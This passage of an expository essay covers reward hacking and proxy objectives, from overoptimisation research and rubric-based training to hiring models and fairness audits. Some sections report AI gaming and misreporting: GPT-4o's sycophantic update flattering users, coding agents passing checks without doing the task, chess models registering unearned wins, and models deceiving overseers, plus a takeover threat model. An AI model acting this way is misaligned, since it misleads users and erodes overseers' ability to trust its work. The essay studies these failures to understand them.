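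More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. A larger language model started with a higher score and gained less, but its score peaked at nearly the same distance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the true score as stopping early and did not improve the score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the model much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods.

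Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to an extremal failure. Optimisation produces answers unlike any in the comparisons, and for those answers, patterns the reward model has learned, such as longer answers being better, no longer hold. Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality cannot explain the fall, because harder selection would then always bring some gain.

These experiments used older models, from the GPT-3 family, and treated a large reward model's scores as the "true" reward. The curves show how a small reward model's scores diverge from the large one's. They do not measure the gap between the large model's scores and what people want, which the researchers name as their main limitation.

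Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their mathematical model, answers vary in quality along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model cannot raise this ceiling, and only more comparisons can.

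They tested how the number of comparisons, M, affects the gain, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and varying M from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain closely followed √(log M), though for the smallest reward model log M fitted about equally well. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. The theory assumes ideal use of the comparisons, so it predicts a gain that levels off and never falls. Real reward models can do worse. Aouad and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

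### Two definitions of reward hacking

Researchers disagree about when to call such a fall reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a language model's probabilities for its answers. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

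J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. Gans's example meets the definition because moving from the first answer to the third does both.

The definition is very strict. In one example from the paper, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner, but the proxy gives no credit for the kitchen. If the robot can only follow fixed plans, the pair is unhackable, because no plan scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. The pair becomes hackable if the robot can also decide by tossing a coin. Cleaning the kitchen, plus the attic if the coin lands heads, is worth an average of 1.5 to the owner but scores an average of only 0.5 on the proxy. Cleaning only the attic scores higher on the proxy, at 1, but is worth less to the owner, also at 1.

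Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states in corrected form. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking. Their definition also counts harmless cases as hackable, such as a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change for a low proxy reward.

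Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose proxies. People pick a measure because it tracks the goal in behaviour they have seen. The definition therefore has two parts:

- A reward counts as a proxy only if it has a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward under a base policy, such as the starting model.
- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

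*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. Under it, picking the best of 100 answers in Gans's example counts as hacking, but picking the best of 5 does not. A disappointing result also doesn't count as hacking if it still beats the starting model. That makes the definition more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it can hide that the model falls far short of what was possible.

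### Limits on distance from the starting model

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition leads to a guarantee. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is another measure of distance. For a single question, it is the sum of π(z)²/π₀(z) over all answers, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours an answer that used to be rare. For a model that always gives Gans's third answer, the KL divergence is 3.9 and χ² is 49.

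With β at 0.035, χ² is only 0.94, and the formula guarantees an average quality of at least 0.83; the actual average is 0.86. For the model that always gives the third answer, the guarantee drops to 0.37, and the actual average is 0.40. A developer who knew ρ and tracked the guarantee could have stopped in time.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on this result in several simulations. In one, self-driving cars help manage motorway traffic. The proxy is average speed, and the true objective is to reduce total commuting time. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the slip roads, which kept the motorway fast but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward for each task. Scales differ between tasks, and higher is better.

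| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the first three tasks, the χ² penalty applies to the situations a policy reaches as well as to its actions. This matters most for insulin, where a slightly smaller dose each time eventually takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. A chatbot that answers a single question has no later situations, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. The χ² penalty's advantage for the chatbot is small compared with the variation between training runs.

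The chatbot's true reward was again a larger reward model. The researchers did not train a chatbot directly on it for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

A further difficulty is that they report each penalty at its best strength, judged by the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that nobody could do this in practice. Their own method considers every possible true reward that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This leads to a tighter guarantee:

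true gain ≥ ρ × proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

For the two policies above, it gives the actual values, 0.86 and 0.40. In simulations, the method did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true one. The method optimises for the worst case, so the first result is unsurprising and the second is better evidence that the method is useful.

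Both guarantees need a value for ρ. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which doesn't show that it was correct. A developer could estimate ρ by asking experts to examine a sample of answers closely and using the correlation with their verdicts. If the experts share a blind spot with the people who made the original comparisons, both the estimate and the guarantee will be too high.

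### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. An update to GPT-4o added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. In its first statement, reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

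The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released the update. The release finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

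The user trial had the same weakness as testing a hiring model on ratings from the managers who produced its training labels. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their approval will agree too much, and it will score higher for this in a trial that measures approval. The testers helped because they judged something other than whether they liked the answers.

This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it includes no measurements. The update combined several changes, so the account cannot show how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over concerns about behaviour even when the trial results are good.

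### When a program checks the answer

Some tasks seem not to need human approval. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. Developers now train models on such checks, a method known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that a passed check is still a proxy because it covers only part of what people want.

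Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a set of problems use valid reasoning and always reach the right answer, while the other 40% use invalid reasoning and are right a quarter of the time. If training rewards solutions based only on the final answer, it rewards 70% of them, and one in seven of those has invalid reasoning. Training makes these invalid solutions more likely along with the valid ones. Adding more problems of the same kind would not change the proportion, but checking the reasoning steps might.

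The survey describes models that invent plausible reasoning for an answer they reached another way, and coding agents that get a passing result without doing the task. Similarly, in the chess experiments, reasoning models registered wins without earning them by legal play. Wang and colleagues also cite recent evidence that models that learn such shortcuts can later misbehave in other settings, for example by deceiving the people who oversee them.

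The Proxy Compression Hypothesis is one explanation for reward hacking. It holds that any reward reduces a complicated goal to one number, so some good and bad answers get the same score, and training drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. Its proponents describe reward hacking as inevitable, which seems too strong. Lost information is harmless when answers with the same score are equally good. For example, someone who only wants the product of two numbers doesn't care how the model found it. The hypothesis is more convincing for software, where the customer needs the program to work in cases that the tests do not cover.

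Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has long warned of a substantial risk that AI systems will take over from people. One of his concerns is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading.

The evidence for his premise is fairly good, since models have repeatedly found ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. His conclusion also requires that models pursue high scores, or something like them, outside training, and become capable enough that people could not stop them. The overoptimisation curves do not show whether this would happen, because Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care, but they were describing much weaker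 systems. OpenAI could withdraw its update after a weekend partly because flattery is easy to notice. A fault that neither users nor testers could recognise might have remained much longer.

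## Choosing a better objective

Despite these problems, an employer still has to choose whom to hire. It can build a fuller objective, keep its values out of training and apply them afterwards, treat its stated objective as only a clue to what it wants, write the goal in words, or decide not to automate the choice. These options help with different obstacles to measuring who should have been hired, but none removes them all.

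### Combining several outcomes

The simplest way to fix an objective that omits something is to add it. The employer could train its model on a weighted sum of output, retention and help to colleagues. Somebody then has to choose the weights, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats such choices as a matter of governance more than engineering. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts. LaCroix points out that an AI system has several principals, including the company that uses it and the people it affects, and that a system with an accurate objective can still serve one group at the expense of the others. In hiring, managers usually set the weights. Employers rarely ask applicants, who have an interest in the choice, or future colleagues, who may have views on how much helpfulness should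 count.

Managers cannot give a usable weight for retention when asked how important it is, because the answer depends on whether a retention score of 8 means eight months or eight years. Asking them to choose between specific applicants works better. In the earlier example, A scored 9, 3 and 4 on output, retention and help, and B scored 6, 8 and 6. If retention and help carry equal weight, a manager who picks B must put a weight below 0.54 on output. If the same manager prefers someone with scores of 8, 5 and 5 to someone with 6, 7 and 6, the weight must also be above 0.43. More questions would narrow the range if the manager answers consistently. Inconsistent answers may mean that the manager has no settled weights.

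When managers disagree, the rule for combining their views can decide who gets hired. Suppose three managers put weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 on output. If they vote, A gets the job by two to one, but if they average their weights, they get 0.47 and B gets the job.

The employer can train a separate model for each outcome and combine their forecasts, instead of training one model on the weighted sum. This works because the best forecast of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the best forecasts of its parts. The employer can then change a weight without retraining, and see which outcome accounts for a high score.

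Some goals work better as constraints, such as a rule that forecast retention must be at least 4. A weight fixes the rate at which the employer trades retention for output, so the level of retention it ends up with depends on who applies. With a constraint, the employer fixes that level instead, and the output it gives up to reach it varies. Constraints suit legal requirements and harms that no gain elsewhere can make up for, such as neglected safety checks. They also suit managers who can agree on a minimum but not on a weight.

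The drawback of a constraint is that meeting it can require giving up a lot on the main objective without anyone having approved the tradeoff. The quota that Li and colleagues tested had this problem in weeks when a group's applicants were weak. A constraint on a forecast can also be arbitrary, because the forecast's error is usually much larger than the difference between applicants at 3.9 and 4.1.

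A composite objective can include parts of the goal that a single proxy omits. It also makes the choice of weights explicit, so people who disagree about them can see and criticise the choice. But every added outcome needs its own records, such as the illness data used in the hospital algorithm's new index. An employer still has records only for the people it hired, and those records may still reflect managers' prejudices.

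### Keeping the costs of errors out of training

Engineers often build value judgments into the loss function. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they multiply the penalty for errors on pneumonia patients by 99. This seems sensible, since it gives worse mistakes more weight in training.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this with a simpler method in *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They used neural networks that diagnose chest X-rays and others that recognise small photographs, and in each test they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. For the simpler method, they trained models with the ordinary loss, which weights all classes equally, and then applied the factor of 99 to the models' forecasts. They trained each kind of model five times, and the table shows averages on images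 held out of training. The weighted loss, where lower is better, is the quantity the first method is designed to minimise. The decision score, where higher is better, gives weighted credit for correct classifications.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs afterwards | Decision score, costs in training | Decision score, costs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
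| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Building the costs into training always gave a worse weighted loss than applying them afterwards. Applying them afterwards reduced the loss by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. In every test except lung infiltration, the worst of the five runs with costs applied afterwards had a lower loss than the best of the five with costs in training.

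Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what a model has learned from how it uses it. Suppose that a patient's X-ray implies a probability q of pneumonia, and that there are only two classes. The output that minimises the weighted loss is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

For a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia, this is 96%, and for one with a 50% chance it is 99%. Both outputs lead to the right decision, which is to treat the case as pneumonia. But because they are almost the same, a model gains little during training by learning to tell these patients apart. It would gain more with the ordinary loss, where the outputs would be 20% and 50%. Making all the weights larger would not help, because engineers would have to offset the change by adjusting the model in smaller steps.

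A model that could learn everything in the data would do equally well under either method, so the problem comes from imperfect learning. In theory, the weighted loss can reward learning more than the ordinary loss does near probabilities of 0 and 1, so weighted training might work better on some easy tasks. The experiments cover only two kinds of image task, and several found little or no effect on final decisions. They are still good evidence against assuming that a loss closer to the designers' values must produce a better model. The weights do matter, since models trained without them did clearly worse on the weighted measures unless the researchers adjusted those models' forecasts.

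This supports training the employer's model to predict success with an ordinary loss and accounting for the costs of mistakes in the threshold, a/(a + b). If bad hires become more expensive, the employer can change the threshold and keep the same model.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion about fairness in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They imagine a public employer that wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group but has only performance reviews that may be biased against that group. In their model, the employer should train the algorithm just as it would if it had no concern for fairness, using every feature that predicts the reviews, including group membership. It should then set a different threshold for the disadvantaged group. In the example of managers who mark people with foreign degrees down by 0.4 points, the employer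 would accept domestic graduates with forecasts of at least 3.5 and foreign graduates with forecasts of at least 3.1.

This works if the employer knows the size of the bias and the bias is the same for everyone in the group. If managers mark down only foreign graduates with strong accents, and the model can infer accents from the applications, the ranking within the group is also wrong and a single threshold for the group cannot fix it. The advice to use every feature also conflicts with Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' finding that dropping one can help, but the two make different assumptions. An employer that knew how much recruiters had overrated rowers could keep the rowing club in the model and correct for it later, while one that didn't know would be safer leaving it out. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 also restricts the method by forbidding different cut-off scores on employment tests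 by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Separating prediction from value judgments makes those judgments easier to find, because they are all in the decision rule. However, the model still predicts Y rather than Y*.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

Designers usually write an objective with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that a system should interpret the objective in that context, as evidence of what its designers want rather than as the goal itself. For example, if a robot's designers thought only about grass and dirt and left lava out of the reward, the robot should not take that omission to mean that they are indifferent to lava.

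The method has three steps:

1. List the goals that the designers might have, and give each a prior probability.
2. For each goal, work out how likely designers who held it would be to write the objective they actually wrote. The assumption is that an objective becomes more likely the better the behaviour it produces, judged by the true goal, in the situations the designers considered.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each goal and rescale the results so that they add up to one. The system then acts cautiously with respect to all the goals that remain plausible.

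Suppose a shop's hiring model ranks applicants by forecast sales. The managers' true goal may be sales alone, or it may be sales without misleading customers, which would take 200 points off the score of anyone likely to mislead them. The managers had only honest applicants in mind when they chose the objective, so the deduction would not have changed who was selected. They were therefore equally likely to choose this objective under either goal, and step 3 leaves the prior probabilities unchanged.

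A new pool contains a dishonest applicant with a forecast of 100 and an honest one with a forecast of 90. If p is the prior probability that the managers care about honesty, the dishonest applicant is worth 100 − 200p on average, so the honest one is the better choice if p is above 5%. The stated objective provides no evidence about whether p is 1% or 50%, so the choice of applicant depends on the prior.

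The method can infer more from the choice of objective if the designers had relevant cases in front of them. Suppose some earlier applicants were dishonest, and that managers who cared about honesty would have chosen a plain sales objective 12% of the time, compared with 88% for managers who cared only about sales. If both kinds of manager were equally likely to begin with, a manager who chose that objective is 88% likely to care only about sales. That conclusion would be wrong if the manager cared about honesty but chose carelessly.

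*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same requirement explicit, since its inference needs a prior over possible true rewards. A cautious system can rely less on exact probabilities by guarding against the worst plausible goal, but this protects only against goals that someone has listed. If nobody thought of honesty, the system would hire the dishonest applicant. If the list included every imaginable objection, the system would reject anybody unusual and so would not explore.

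Collecting more observations is another way to depend less on the prior. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines them into one. This reduced the designers' work and improved performance. A retailer could ask each branch manager to write an objective for that branch's recent vacancies, and differences between the objectives would reveal considerations that head office had missed.

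Inverse reward design suits robots better than recruitment because it assumes that designers choose objectives that work in the situations they know. A robot's designers can check their objective by watching the robot cross a field, but an employer cannot check its objective in this way even on last year's applicants, so its choice of objective is weaker evidence about its goal. The method might still help to spot unfamiliar applications and pass them to a person.

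### Writing the goal in words

Language models let people state a goal in ordinary sentences and have a model judge whether an answer meets it. In rubric-based training, each question comes with a list of weighted criteria, such as "mentions the main side effects". A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the combined weight of the desirable features present and the undesirable features absent, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

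An employer might give 3 points for relevant experience, 2 for having managed people and −2 for claims without evidence. An applicant who has the experience but has never managed anyone scores (3 + 2)/7, or 0.71, where the 2 is for making no unsupported claims. If the same applicant invents a management job and the judge believes it, the score rises to 1, because the penalty applies only if the judge detects the invention.

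Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often such errors contribute to the reward. They trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with its answers graded by either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models checked the judges' decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

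With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave answers credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for things the answer did not include, or for being on roughly the right topic.

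*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus the judge's biases plus noise. This has the same form as Y = Y* + B, with the judge in place of the employer's managers. So judging against a text does move part of the proxy to the judge, though a better judge reduces that part.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that better judging did not solve. They compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the same model before training. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

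The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were wrong. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they did not retrain the model with different rubrics. The panel also consisted of language models, which may miss the same errors as one another, although it agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as the experts agreed among themselves.

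Several partial remedies exist. Mahmoud and colleagues compare how likely the trained model is to write the same answers when it is shown the rubric and when it isn't. The gap narrows as training makes the model behave as if it could see the rubric, and in their experiments it stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked. A developer could use this as a signal to stop training without needing a panel. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random set of criteria from each rubric at every training step, so that the model never has a fixed target to exploit. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubrics for faults and repairs them before training starts.

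Developers also publish general descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) reorganises the company's description around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision drops much of the detailed style guidance and explains how models should use context to understand what people intend.

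The change moves away from a checklist that a model can satisfy point by point. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the difficulty this creates. A model that only follows instructions literally, or seeks immediate approval, fails in cases that people did not anticipate. But one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes the choice away from them. Under the Spec, the model should point out what the person may have overlooked and then let them decide.

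Mowshowitz thinks this is sound, but notes that the five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give no guidance in hard cases. An employer's written policy can fail in the same way. Everyone would reject applicant C, who scored worst on everything, so an example about C would not help anyone choose between A and B. Written values also have to influence training somehow, and whatever judges the model's behaviour against them can make mistakes like those in the rubric experiments. It is too early to know whether the revision has made OpenAI's models behave better.

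In hiring, the advantage of a written goal is that the model does not need past hiring decisions as labels. A language model can compare an application with a description of the job, so it need not copy what earlier recruiters did. But applicants now learn what earns credit and supply it, as the trained model did in the rubric experiments. A rubric that mostly rewards mentioning things encourages applicants to mention everything. The employer still has to find out whether people who score well do the job well. The admissions experiment used its rubric more cautiously, with a separate model learning from data how much each feature should count.

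### Leaving the decision to people

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, questions whether employers should look for a better objective at all. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict an individual's future, then using the prediction to make decisions about that person. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight important applications to study, including HireVue's hiring software.

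Developers justify such systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but the paper argues that the systems fail by these standards. It cites the familiar problems of flawed labels, unrepresentative training data, gaming, and good predictions that do not lead to good decisions. It also argues that life outcomes are hard to predict by any method, and that giving people a proper way to challenge decisions uses up much of the money that automation was supposed to save. The paper finds that these criticisms apply to all eight systems and that redesign would not easily avoid them. It concludes that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful, rather than critics having to show that it is harmful.

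The usual reply is that human recruiters also use proxies, such as the name of a university or shared hobbies. Recruiters at the Fortune 500 company that Li and colleagues studied seem to have chosen badly by the company's own standard. Software can also be easier to inspect than a recruiter's mind. In Rambachan and colleagues' model, a regulator who can see a firm's data, training procedure and decision rule can detect discrimination that human decision-makers could hide, so algorithms reduce discrimination compared with people deciding alone. The model assumes that firms disclose all of this, which employers rarely do, and that the groups are equally productive after accounting for their recorded characteristics.

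The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks that removing the model removes the proxy, but it does not show that the model is better. Recruiters differ, so an applicant whom one undervalues may impress another, while a model repeats its mistake with every applicant and with every employer that buys it. A recruiter can also be asked for reasons and can notice something that no form records. Which is better depends on the particular model and recruiters, and the ideal evidence would be a comparison of their choices with Y*.

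An employer could combine the two by using a model to exclude people who clearly cannot do the job and drawing lots among the rest. In the earlier table for a proxy with a correlation of 0.5, selecting the top 1% of applicants gains 1.33 standard deviations, while choosing at random from the top 10% gains 0.88. The employer would lose about a third of the gain, but small errors in the scores would matter much less, and the results for people hired from lower down the list would show whether the scores predict performance.

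### Does a loss have to represent the goal?

All these methods except the last try to bring the objective closer to what people want. The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that this is the wrong goal for advanced AI systems. In his view, a loss function shapes a network during training as a chisel shapes a statue, so it does not have to resemble what people want from the network.

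In Turner's example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs first gives it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat leads to the right behaviour even though lifted paws are not what the trainer wants. Similarly, people learn through the brain's reward system without making its activity their goal. For example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not trying to maximise his own reward.

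Turner also thinks the usual plan is dangerous. It requires an objective that is safe for a very capable system to pursue as hard as it can, and a system that cares only about its score on that objective. For example, a system that cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from a plan does not care about the diamonds themselves, and will look for plans that fool the evaluator. Turner is 95% confident that objectives for real tasks will always contain errors that allow this. He would rather train a system to care about diamonds directly, among other things, and thinks the loss used in training need not measure diamonds reliably.

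Part of this is well supported. In the X-ray tests, a loss that ignored the engineers' values produced models that were better when judged by those values. Ng's method of rewarding progress also changes the reward without changing which behaviour is best.

The main answer to Turner is that training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the system wants a high score. The language model trained on rubrics wrote longer and less accurate answers because the judge had rewarded such answers, and this explanation does not assume that the model cared about rubrics. A reward that favours bad behaviour is therefore a fault on Turner's account as well. He could reply that this is a reason to avoid rewarding bad behaviour during training, which is much easier than writing an objective with no errors. That seems right, but designers still have to recognise bad behaviour to avoid rewarding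 it.

The second difficulty is knowing which loss will produce which motives, which Turner describes as the central unsolved problem. His evidence comes mostly from people and animals, and the dog's trainer can see whether the dog is standing up. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, compares the idea that training produces reward-seeking systems to Newtonian mechanics. He compares the chisel view to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to use. Until someone can use the chisel view to predict how a large model will behave in new situations, developers have good reason to keep asking what their objectives reward.

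The objection makes little difference to the hiring model, which produces a forecast and has no motives to shape. The X-ray tests suggest that an employer may well get a better forecast from a loss that does not express the employer's values. But the researchers in those tests could compare the two methods because they knew which patients had been labelled with pneumonia. An employer cannot make that comparison, because it has no record of who should have been hired.

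## Auditing a hiring model without the true answer

One standard for a fair hiring model is equal opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016. A model meets it by accepting the same share of the people who should have been hired in every group:

P(accepted | Y* = 1, group 1) = P(accepted | Y* = 1, group 2)

An auditor cannot calculate either side from an employer's records, because both depend on Y*. Suppose a model accepts 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and the employer somehow knows that 30 of those men and 24 of those women should have been hired. If 20 of the rejected men and 16 of the rejected women should also have been hired, the model accepted 60% of the suitable people in both groups. If the number of rejected women who should have been hired is 26 instead, the model accepted 48% of the suitable women. The audit's result therefore depends on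 whether ten rejected women should have been hired, and the employer has no further information about them.

Auditors often use the proxy label, Y, instead of the true answer. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) shows how large a gap between groups this can hide. Its example measures how often a model selects people who should not have got an interview. Past decisions mark 100 younger and 100 older applicants as unsuitable, and the model selects 30 of the younger ones and 20 of the older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Now suppose recruiters had wrongly invited another 20 younger applicants and wrongly rejected 20 of the 100 older ones, and that the model selects 15 from each of these groups of 20. With the labels corrected, the model selects 45 of 120 unsuitable younger applicants and 5 of 80 unsuitable older ones, a gap of about 31 points.

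Several other checks need no value for Y*. Each can expose particular faults, but none can establish that a model picks the right people.

### Selection rates

The simplest check compares how often the model selects people from each group. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a model recommends 120 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, the rates are 60% and 45%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group.

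Low ratios can arise by chance when there are few applicants, so auditors also calculate

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A value of at least 1.96 counts as statistically significant. In the example z is 3.0, so the model shows adverse impact. If it had recommended 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be only 0.95.

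A program that ignores the applications and recommends each person by coin toss will, with enough applicants, recommend about half the men and half the women, so its impact ratio will be close to 1 and it will pass. Even a perfect model can fail. If the employer should hire 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, perhaps because its advertisements reached few qualified women, a model that picks exactly those people has a ratio of 0.7. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but a high ratio is not evidence that the model can tell a good applicant from a bad one.

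### Three million applicants and one vendor

The result also depends on which applications the calculation includes. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* covers 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. All of the employers used models from pymetrics, which has applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database.

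Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio of any group's rate to the White rate is 0.90, well above the 0.80 threshold in the US four-fifths rule. But US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each position where at least 30 applicants had given their race. After correcting for the number of tests, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883.

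These jobs attracted 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people.

Pooling the positions hides this because differences in opposite directions cancel. The researchers point out that a model could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. The disparities appeared even though the games contain no obvious information about race and pymetrics tries to remove such disparities from every model. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers expect that complete data would reveal more adverse impact.

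Impact ratios also miss harm to individuals that is unrelated to their group. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than would be expected if each model had judged them independently. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment with about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies.

To see whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers ran the gameplay of 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. The researchers then simulated people who apply to more positions, but only to those that share applicants with the positions they had already chosen. Such people would need 25 applications to reduce their chance of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models were independent. An auditor who examined one employer at a time would miss this pattern.

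### Matched applications

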